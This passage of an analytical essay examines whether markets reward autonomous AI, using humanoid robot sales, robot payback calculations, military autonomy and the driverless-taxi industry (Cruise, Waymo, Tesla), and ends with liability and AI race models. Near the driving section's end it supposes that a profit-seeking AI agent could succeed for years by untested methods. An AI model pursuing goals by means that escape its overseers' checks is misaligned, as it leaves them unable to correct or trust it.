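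The gap somewhat overstates investors' preference for software, because the table counts money spent building a general model under models, even though it can later control a robot. The figures also leave out most Chinese state funding and what established companies spend on their own machines. Still, if investors expected most near-term profit to come from physical action, its share would probably be well above 5%.

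Customers' spending shows a similar pattern. The International Federation of Robotics puts the value of a year's industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. Stanford HAI cites estimates that annualised revenue had reached about $25 billion at OpenAI and $19 billion at Anthropic by early 2026. However, a factory buys a robot once and uses it for years, but keeps paying for a software subscription, so one year's sales understate how much work robots do.

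### What are humanoid robots for?

Humanoid robots are a better test of demand for AI that acts, because their makers promise one machine for many jobs. The market-research firm IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000 shipped in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000, because it included only robots taller than 140 cm that customers bought for commercial work other than research and entertainment.

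The research firm Counterpoint estimated that makers shipped 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, three times as many as a year earlier. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use, from which we can estimate the number of robots in each category.

| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
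| Data production and research | 27.0% | 5,900 |
| Guiding visitors in public places | 19.0% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

Factories and logistics firms thus took about 3,900 humanoids in six months. At the 2025 rate, factories would have installed about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in that time.

Figures from Smart Analytics Global, a rival firm, seem to contradict Counterpoint's but may be compatible with them. The firm counted 19,100 humanoids and said that "industrial and commercial applications" made up more than 70% of shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Everything in Counterpoint's table except data production and research adds up to 70.3%, which is consistent with that share if robots that dance at shopping centres count as commercial.

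Many of the 5,900 robots in data production and research are there to record movements that other robots can learn from, so buying them is closer to investment than to productive use.

Orders can be misleading too, because a state-owned company may have reasons to buy Chinese robots that a private one would not. Fortune (2026), citing Morgan Stanley, reports that state-owned enterprises placed many of the humanoid robot orders in China in 2025, worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) in total. Some were for power plants and data centres and others for entertainment.

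The sellers are still doing well. Unitree, one of the two largest, made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Under P3, markets multiply whatever delivers more, and many of these robots deliver an audience. A company that gets rich this way can afford to develop a robot for factories, but it can also keep improving how its robots dance.

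The most recent growth came from parks, shops and reception desks. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, and that one theme park operator expected to have about 1,000 by the end of the year. Pharmacies using Galbot's robots had moved from a trial to daily operation. Manufacturing and warehouse work was still at the proof-of-concept stage, although Counterpoint expected it to grow more noticeably in the first half of 2027.

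Announced plans are even less reliable. Toyota has estimated that it may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, and Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak* wrongly described them all as humanoid. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that most would be conventional machines, many of them replacing old ones, and that Toyota has no approved budget for them.

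### How does a robot turn a sentence into a movement?

Hopes for humanoid robots rest largely on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and output movements.

1. The model divides the latest camera image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction.
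2. It combines these lists, so that the patches showing the cup and the sink have the most influence on what comes next. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from pictures and text on the internet, which is why it can recognise a cup it has never handled.
3. It outputs the next movement, which specifies how far to shift and turn the hand and whether to close the gripper.
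4. The motors make the movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early model of this kind from 2023, divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and predicted the right step, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. If the hand could move 10 cm along one axis, each step would be about 0.4 mm. Many later models produce a short stretch of continuous motion instead.

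The model learns mainly by imitation. People operate a robot by remote control, or do the task by hand while wearing sensors, and training adjusts the model until its movements match theirs. If someone moves the cup, the next picture shows it in its new place and the robot reaches there instead. This is goal-directed behaviour in the sense of P4, but the goal comes from the instruction, and the robot has no further goal once the cup is in the sink.

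Developers have far less training data for movement than for language. Language models could learn from billions of existing web pages, but there was no comparable record of physical skills such as how hard to squeeze a paper cup. Robots also practise slowly. Toyota's experimental robot ELEY folded a T-shirt 1,500 times over two weeks before it could do so almost without fault, according to Ekonomim. A software agent could attempt a programming task 1,500 times in an afternoon by running many copies at once. Stanford HAI reports that the best accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on similar computing work, rose from 20% to 77.3% in about a year.

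Physical practice also wears out a robot's joints, and a failed attempt can break a cup or hurt someone. Once one robot has learned a skill, its maker can copy the model to every identical robot, as in Drexler's fleet of cars. But a different gripper or a badly lit kitchen may require more training. This also makes the robot harder to sell, because customers can learn little from a demonstration in the maker's laboratory about how it will perform in their own building.

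Companies rarely publish success rates from customers' sites. One of the more detailed accounts came from Figure AI, an American humanoid maker, in November 2025. Its robots had spent about eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, operating for about 1,250 hours and loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts onto welding fixtures. Figure's target was to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift, with no human intervention. The account is the company's own, and the 99% is a target rather than an independently measured success rate.

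Even 99% may be too low for a factory. The totals work out to 72 parts an hour, or 720 in a ten-hour shift, so a robot that met the target exactly would misplace about seven of them. If each mistake stopped the line for five minutes, the plant would lose more than half an hour of production.

### When does a robot pay for itself?

A simple calculation helps to explain why factories buy so many arms and so few humanoids. Let *w* be what an hour of human labour costs, *H* the hours the robot works in a year, *s* its speed relative to a person, *v* the hours of human supervision it needs for each hour it works, and *m* its yearly maintenance. Then

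yearly saving = w × H × (s − v) − m

and the payback time is the price divided by the yearly saving.

Smart Analytics Global expects sales of about 60,000 humanoids and $1.6 billion in 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). The average price would be about $26,700. Assuming that labour costs $25 an hour and that a robot works 2,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, with six minutes of supervision an hour and $3,000 a year in maintenance, it would save its buyer $17,000 a year before the purchase price.

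| Change to the assumptions | Yearly saving | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $17,000 | 1.6 years |
| Price doubles to $53,400 | $17,000 | 3.1 years |
| Robot works 1,360 hours, the yearly rate at BMW | $10,600 | 2.5 years |
| Robot works at a quarter of a person's speed | $4,500 | 5.9 years |
| One person supervises four robots | $9,500 | 2.8 years |
| One person supervises two robots | −$3,000 | Never |
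| One person operates each robot remotely | −$28,000 | Never |

Whether a robot pays for itself depends most on the difference between its speed and the supervision it needs. If a robot works at half a person's speed and takes up half of someone's time, it saves no labour, and a factory would lose money on it even if it were free. If the robot does save labour, doubling its price only delays the payback.

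The International Federation of Robotics says most applications of humanoid robots remain specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. It sees no strong business case for them yet, particularly in industry. Fortune quotes an analyst who calls the robots expensive, fragile and dependent on highly structured surroundings.

The robot must also last long enough to pay for itself. Industrial robots seem to do so easily. Factories installed just over 600,000 in 2025 and the number in use grew by about 410,000, so they retired under 200,000, or about 4% of the stock. That rate is consistent with a working life of more than a decade, although the size of the stock is an estimate. Humanoids have no such record. AgiBot, the market leader, began mass production of two of its models only in 2025 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). If a humanoid wore out after three years, the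 one that worked at a quarter of a person's speed would never earn back its price.

Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle to factories buying humanoids. Dividing the $16.7 billion market for industrial robots by the 542,000 that factories installed in 2024 gives about $30,800 each, slightly more than the average price of a humanoid. The comparison is rough, because the humanoid average includes many small models and an industrial arm also needs fittings, safety barriers and engineers to install it. But factories are buying hundreds of thousands of machines in roughly this price range, and they buy the ones that work at full speed without supervision.

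A cheap remote operator could change the result without any improvement in AI. If someone in another country operated the robot for $5 an hour, it would do $12.50 worth of labour an hour at half speed, save $12,000 a year after maintenance, and pay for itself in 2.2 years. Robots could then spread widely in physical work while a person still controlled each movement, which is nearly the opposite of what P2 predicts. Remote control can also make sense where sending a person is dangerous, as in parts of a power plant.

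### One job or many?

So far, buyers have mostly chosen machines that do one kind of job in surroundings arranged to suit the machine. A general-purpose robot might take some of these sales by reducing the cost of switching tasks. Suppose engineers charge $50,000 to set up an ordinary robot arm for each new task, and the arm then saves $50,000 a year. A humanoid of similar price saves only $20,000 a year but can start a new task as soon as someone describes it. The arm costs $50,000 more at the start and saves $30,000 more each year, so it is the better choice for tasks lasting more than 20 months.

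A robot arm suits a factory that welds the same car body for five years, while a workshop that makes something different every month might prefer a humanoid. Better models would make general robots faster, and so suitable for more jobs. Arms would suit more jobs if they were cheaper to set up, and the International Federation of Robotics expects easier programming to open automation to new customers.

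Even if general robots won the market, this would not show that buyers wanted open-ended pursuit of goals. The workshop's owner wants a machine that can do whichever task they name, then stop and wait for the next one. A machine that invented tasks would use up materials and get in the way. The purchases are fairly good evidence for P2 in repetitive physical work, but they are little evidence that buyers want robots with long-term aims.

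Counting robots could overlook the most goal-directed part of a system. In a large warehouse, one program may direct hundreds of simple robots. If that program also learned to order stock, hire staff and redesign the building to meet a yearly target, it would be acting on the physical world over long periods, even though each robot only carried shelves. Robot sales figures would not show this change.

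This has started to happen in the small market for laboratories where AI runs experiments. Software proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software uses that result to choose the next experiment. Gwern described this kind of learning by choosing. Periodic Labs, a start-up that wants to build such laboratories, raised $300 million in 2025, but this investment is not evidence of productive use.

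In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software revised the recipes when they failed. Other chemists, including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, re-examined the measurements and argued that the lab had not discovered any new materials and that its automated analysis had misidentified some of the products. Robots can greatly increase the number of experiments, but someone still has to check the results, and that can become the new bottleneck.

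The A-Lab chose its own steps towards a result and changed them when they failed, so it was much more goal-directed than a welding arm. But people gave it the list of compounds to make, and it could use only the powders and furnaces in the room.

### What do armies select for?

Armies choose machines differently from firms because they buy to avoid defeat rather than to make a profit. An army with worse drones than its enemy may lose a war, so it might buy an autonomous system that would never pay for itself in a factory, and buy it before anyone is sure that it works.

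Autonomy is also especially valuable in war. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that needs approval for every action may then be useless. If one side stops waiting for human approval, the other has a reason to do the same, as with Gwern's trading firms. But a country at war often can't withdraw the way a slow trading firm can leave the market.

Government demand already looks large compared with private investment. For fiscal year 2026, the US Department of Defense requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about two and a half times what private investors put into defence AI companies worldwide in 2025. But a budget request is only a plan, and the department's plans can fall short. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, but press reports after the deadline put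 deliveries in the hundreds.

Official policy also limits what the department can buy. The 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a human in the loop as defined here, because a commander could exercise judgment by approving a mission and leaving the individual actions to the machine. The level of judgment considered appropriate could easily change if the country were losing a war.

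Military demand could also affect civilian markets. An army may pay for navigation or machine vision that no warehouse would have funded, and companies can later sell much of that technology to civilian customers. This gives P3 another route, in which a design spreads because a government paid for its expensive early development.

But armies have an unusually strong interest in obedience, since a weapon that doesn't follow orders may kill their own soldiers. They have good reason to want a drone that can finish its assigned mission after losing contact, and as much reason to reject one that might choose a different mission.

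## What happened when driver assistance competed with driverless cars?

Taxi passengers want a similar kind of obedience. The car should find its way round a closed road but never choose another destination. Unlike armies, they can buy several products that do the same physical job with different amounts of human involvement. Someone crossing Phoenix can drive with directions from a map app, let their own car steer while they watch the road, or hail a driverless taxi. This makes driving the best available test of P2 and P3, and of the opposing view that markets favour well-controlled AI.

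### From route advice to an empty driver's seat

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Four of the levels matter here.

| Level | Example | Who steers and brakes? | Who watches the road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Map application | The driver | The driver |
| 2 | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), General Motors' Super Cruise | The car | The driver |
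| 3 | Systems that drive in slow motorway traffic | The car | The car, until it asks the driver to take over |
| 4 | Waymo's taxis | The car, within a set area | The car |

Level 2 driver assistance is a supervised agent rather than tool AI as defined here, because the car steers without waiting for approval. The driver watches and takes over when something looks wrong, much as experienced users of Claude Code do. The closest competition has therefore been between supervised and unsupervised agents. Neither has replaced map applications, since drivers still use them and a driverless taxi also needs a route.

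Supervising a car is harder than supervising a program. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 190 feet in the two seconds a driver might need to look up and react. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, spent almost three years investigating Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system. When it closed the case in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. By then, Tesla had recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers.

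### Why did Uber and Cruise leave?

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's prototype driverless cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors detected her, but Raconteur reported that Uber had tuned the software too far towards ignoring harmless objects such as plastic bags. An employee sat at the wheel to catch such mistakes, but federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

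Uber suspended testing after the crash and later resumed it on a small scale. In December 2020 it transferred its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in the company, receiving Aurora shares in return. Investors had valued the unit at $7.25 billion the year before. The crash wasn't the only cause, because the pandemic had given Uber other reasons to drop a business that lost money.

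Cruise, which General Motors controlled, got further. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless taxis across San Francisco at all hours. Communications of the ACM published a sceptic's complaint that the technology was not yet ready. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The software misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor crash, but the software had not recognised that she was under the car.

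California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and said one reason was that the company had misrepresented what happened. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. It cited growing competition and the time and money it would need to expand. It kept Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system that requires human supervision, and moved Cruise's technical work into it.

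Safety was not the only thing that decided which companies survived. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen owned, had no comparable accident but closed in October 2022 because its owners had lost confidence that fully driverless cars would make money soon enough. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has taken over most of the market that these companies left. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It now operates in 15 American markets. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. A recall in June covered the whole fleet of 3,871 cars, so 500,000 rides a week would mean an average of roughly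 18 rides per car per day.

Investors have responded as P3 predicts. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion and borrowed another $5 billion in October, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). But passengers' fares fall far short of paying for this growth. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and an internet business, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Hong (2026) calculated in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the division lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. Waymo's design has spread and many people like using it, but investors are still betting that it will become profitable.

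According to California regulatory data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Waymo provided about 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. However, its cars there drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have outgrown demand, or Waymo may be preparing to serve new areas.

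The same data show how little human help the cars now need. Waymo's remote staff assisted them 161,824 times in the quarter, or about once every 200 miles. If each intervention took three minutes and the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, an hour of driving would need about 13 seconds of human attention, compared with a full hour from a taxi driver. Waymo must also pay people to wait for calls, clean the cars and collect any that get stuck, so the saving in labour is smaller than this suggests.

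### A fault in every car

Cars that run the same software also share its faults. Waymo has repeatedly issued recalls, which for a driverless fleet usually means updating the software.

| Date | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | Recall of about 3,000 cars |
| May 2026 | Entered flooded streets | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas |
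| May and June 2026 | Drove into closed freeway lanes | Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled 3,871 cars |
| November 2026 | Drove into closed freeway lanes again | California barred Waymo from freeways, and Waymo issued another recall |

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* covers most of these events. The freeway problem is especially revealing because Waymo thought it had fixed it. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the reason given in the recall filing was that cars failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways on 29 July.

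On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California banned the cars from its freeways on 11 November and wants proof that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. On 20 November the Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that the company was still working on a remedy and that nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes.

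The school-bus fix may have failed as well. On 9 November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

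### Tesla sells both products

Tesla instead sold supervised driving to its customers for years while Elon Musk promised that they would soon not need to supervise. It began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. By April 2026 it was running some cars in Dallas without supervision, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), and it added its two-seat Cybercab there on 19 November.

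The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so its occupants can't supervise it. Commercial rides started in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. The audit, described in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines how Tesla certified that a car without manual controls met the federal safety standards. American carmakers can certify their own vehicles, so Tesla didn't need permission first. The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026) reports that some Model Y cars in Tesla's taxi network still carried human monitors in October.

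Tesla is also one of the few companies to have priced both supervised and driverless driving. In early 2026 its American customers paid $99 a month for supervised driving. It has invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month. The extra $200 a month suggests that Tesla expects customers to place a high value on not having to watch the road, though it isn't a clean measure of what they would pay for that, because a Cybercab is useless without the subscription.

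### The Chinese operators

Baidu's service, Apollo Go, was providing 250,000 driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, a scale comparable to Waymo's. Its purpose-built car costs less than $30,000. Pony.ai said in November 2025 that its newest cars were covering their costs in Guangzhou, with an average of 23 orders a day. This is the company's own figure and excludes research spending. It is still some of the best evidence for P2, because removing the driver saves less in Guangzhou than in San Francisco, where wages are higher.

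Pony.ai also stayed in the market after one of its driverless cars crashed. The car hit a road sign in California in October 2021, and IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* attributes the crash to faulty software. California suspended the company's driverless testing permit, but Pony.ai kept developing its cars and expanded in China. A ban in one place doesn't remove a design from the whole market if regulators elsewhere will license it.

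Chinese carmakers have made driver assistance cheaper still. In February 2025 BYD said it would put its system in nearly all its models at no extra charge, including one that cost less than $10,000. This brings assistance to many more people than any taxi fleet could reach, but makes it hard to earn money from assistance as a separate product.

### How safe are the two kinds of car?

Waymo has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. In a 2025 paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who worked for the company, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. The benchmark was based mainly on police reports and adjusted for where the taxis drove. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and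 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles in five cities, up to June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected at the benchmark rate.

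These differences are too large for chance to explain, but some of the assumptions favour Waymo. An empty taxi has no occupant to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one. Waymo carried a passenger on 52% of its miles in California last quarter. If all its injury crashes are attributed to that share of its miles, the rate rises to about 1.29 per million miles, still 66% below the benchmark. This adjustment is harsh on Waymo, since human taxi drivers also spend part of the day looking for passengers.

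The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. That is the right comparison for predicting what happens when driverless taxis replace ordinary traffic, but a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison, because at the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, we would expect about three in the distance Waymo has covered.

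Outsiders have checked parts of Waymo's safety record. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than with human drivers. Waymo employees were among the study's authors, so it was only partly independent. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. In California, reported collisions fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, or 6.0 per million miles. The state counts every contact, however slight, so there is no good equivalent figure for human drivers.

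None of these measures would detect a car that passed a school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's cars can crash far less often than human drivers and still make mistakes that very few humans would, such as following another Waymo into a closed lane.

Much less is known about Tesla's safety. It reports that its supervised cars go several times further between major crashes than the average American car. But its cars are newer and driven on different roads, and the figures measure the software and the driver together. If the driver takes over in time to prevent a crash, the software's mistake isn't counted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found little evidence in 2024 that partial automation prevented crashes in the BMW and Nissan cars it studied.

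Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) reports that federal data listed eight crashes involving the Cybercab in its first two months. Four involved driverless taxis in Austin travelling at less than five miles an hour, and nobody was injured. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and human supervisors, and one of these crashes happened at 53 miles an hour in Philadelphia. Without the number of miles driven, it's impossible to tell from these figures whether the Cybercab is safer than a Waymo or a human driver. A petitioner has also sent NHTSA three videos that allegedly show Tesla's taxis speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes linked to the complaint, which the agency is still evaluating.

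### Which product earns more?

Driver assistance has far more users than driverless cars. Tesla reported about 1.1 million customers for supervised driving at the end of 2025, roughly 70% of whom had bought it outright. If the remaining 330,000 each paid $99 a month, Tesla would receive about $390 million a year from them. Waymo doesn't publish its revenue, but at an assumed average of $20 a ride, it would receive about $520 million a year from 500,000 rides a week.

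| | Tesla's supervised subscriptions | Waymo's taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 330,000 | 3,871 |
| Estimated yearly revenue | $390 million | $520 million |
| Estimated revenue per car | $1,200 | $134,000 |

A driverless taxi thus brings in about a hundred times as much revenue per car, which helps to explain why Tesla wants to enter the business. Most of the difference comes from selling the whole journey instead of a feature. A taxi fare has to cover the car, electricity, cleaning and repairs, which Tesla's customers pay for themselves. Supervised driving could easily be more profitable at present, because Tesla adds it to cars that people were buying anyway, but neither company reports enough to show which business is more profitable.

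The two products also often compete for different purchases. Someone with a long commute may want driver assistance in their own car and a driverless taxi after dinner. Waymo covers about 50 million miles a quarter, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive. P2 has good support where the customer would otherwise pay a driver, but driverless taxis have hardly begun to replace cars driven by people.

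### Does poorly controlled AI fail to pay?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that market forces will mostly favour human control, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". Their main example is self-driving cars. They describe Waymo as cautious, Cruise and Tesla as aggressive, and Uber's unit as notoriously lax. Waymo now leads the market, and Uber and Cruise have left it. They believe safety contributed to this result, and that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind.

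Waymo succeeded by removing the driver, which is compatible with P2 because Narayanan and Kapoor don't think control requires a person to approve every action. They expect that in most cases such an arrangement would become a formality or lose to a less safe rival. They prefer methods such as audits, monitoring and automatic shutdown, which let a machine act while people oversee the system as a whole. Waymo's remote staff and limited service areas fit this description well. The market can therefore favour both machines that act alone and the companies that control them best.

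Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of four companies is weaker evidence than it first appears. Alphabet could afford to lose billions while Waymo drove cautiously, so its money may explain both Waymo's safety and its survival. Argo AI had no owner willing to bear such losses for as long, and it closed without a scandal. Tesla has faced lawsuits and investigations for years, as they acknowledge, but it is now expanding the product its critics considered reckless. The Cybercab will be a strong counterexample if it succeeds despite a poor safety record. If it turns out to be safe, it will be harder to say whether Tesla's earlier approach was poor control or just a different way to collect data.

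Regulators did the selecting here. They took Cruise off California's roads 22 days after the accident, before its passengers had much chance to decide whether to keep using it. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation played a small but helpful role. The Cruise case suggests that the role was larger, because the threat of losing a licence can make safety valuable to a company even when customers would accept more risk.

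Waymo's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much business a company loses after a lesser failure. Its California rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to an average of 288,000 in July and August, during and just after the freeway pause, then reached about 357,000 a week in September. Hubbard thinks the pause coincides with the dip, but other causes are possible. If the pause caused the whole dip, a serious and repeated fault reduced Waymo's California rides by 13% for a few months. That gives the company a reason to fix its cars, but is far from making them unprofitable.

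Rules adopted in April 2026 also let California's DMV restrict part of a driverless service. In November, it barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets. Partial restrictions probably make officials more willing to act, since they no longer have to choose between a warning and a shutdown. They also reduce the risk to a company of releasing a feature too early.

### Would the same thing happen outside driving?

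A car crash is unusually easy to notice and to blame on someone. The car records what it did, the police arrive, and bystanders film the scene. The video of the Waymo on Interstate 280 had more than 3.3 million views within days. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause. They think market forces arguably failed to make social media companies put users' welfare ahead of revenue, and that regulators were slow to act. If an AI gave slightly biased financial advice to a million people, the harm would be hard to notice and trace, as it is with social media.

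Driving also had a century of rules and licences before driverless cars arrived, and the mistakes were small enough for companies to learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through repeated driving and data collection, because safety limited how fast each round could go, while a similar cycle took AlphaZero only hours. They accept that their optimism might be wrong if one company became so large that its bankruptcy came too late to prevent a catastrophe, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

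Visible failures can also make a market too cautious, because people hear about deaths caused by driverless cars but can't identify who would have died if a human had been driving. Semafor cites a 2017 RAND report that found that releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, compared with waiting until they were nearly perfect.

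The biggest difference between a driverless taxi and an AI agent told to increase a company's profits may be the goal. The taxi has to reach one address without hitting anything, and a regulator can check whether it did both. Acquiring money or more computers wouldn't help it, and its task ends when the passenger gets out. The agent's task has no such end point, and the agent might do well for years by methods that nobody had thought to test.

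## Do liability, insurance, law and reputation make caution profitable?

The owner of such an agent would test its methods more carefully if every harm they caused came back as a bill. Usually a company pays for only part of the damage. The break-even rule for human review therefore needs one more factor. A firm that considers only its own costs should drop the reviewer when

review cost > error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error × share of the loss the firm bears

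The AI in the earlier example makes a mistake in 2% of jobs, and a reviewer who charges $20 a job would catch half of those mistakes. The review therefore prevents a mistake in 1% of jobs. If each mistake costs $10,000, the review saves an average of $100 a job, and a firm that bore the whole loss would pay for it. A firm that bears a tenth of the loss would save only $10 a job, so it drops the review. This leaves the firm $10 a job better off and everyone else, between them, $90 a job worse off.

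A rival that kept its reviewers for reasons of conscience would spend $10 more per job and might eventually lose its customers. With these figures, caution is profitable only if the firm bears at least a fifth of the loss. Lawsuits, insurance premiums and lost customers can raise that share. A regulator can also require the review.

### When does safety pay?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explain when companies can expect to profit from safe products. Customers pay less for a dangerous product if they know how dangerous it is, and a company that plans to stay in business has to protect its reputation. Where customers can't judge how safe a product is, or where it harms other people, courts can award compensation and regulators can set minimum standards.

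They think all of this applies to AI, but more weakly than in most industries:

- Customers can't inspect a neural network. They could wait to see which systems cause accidents, but some accidents may be irreversible.
- Developers may not know how risky their own systems are, and regulators may know even less.
- Much of the harm falls on outsiders. If a court buys biased software to assess defendants, the defendants suffer for it.
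- Some harm, such as declining trust in what people read online, has too many causes for a judge to charge it to one company.
- A disaster could cost more than any company or insurer can pay.
- A company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

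Drug companies also gain a lot by getting to market first, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers make them pay for more of their failures. Competition doesn't have to make products dangerous if selling dangerous ones is unprofitable. Being first may also matter less than people assume, because later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes. If that holds for AI, companies have less reason to neglect safety.

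### What does a race add?

A company that expected to pay the full cost of its accidents might still take risks to beat a rival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016).

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

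Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

(If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.)

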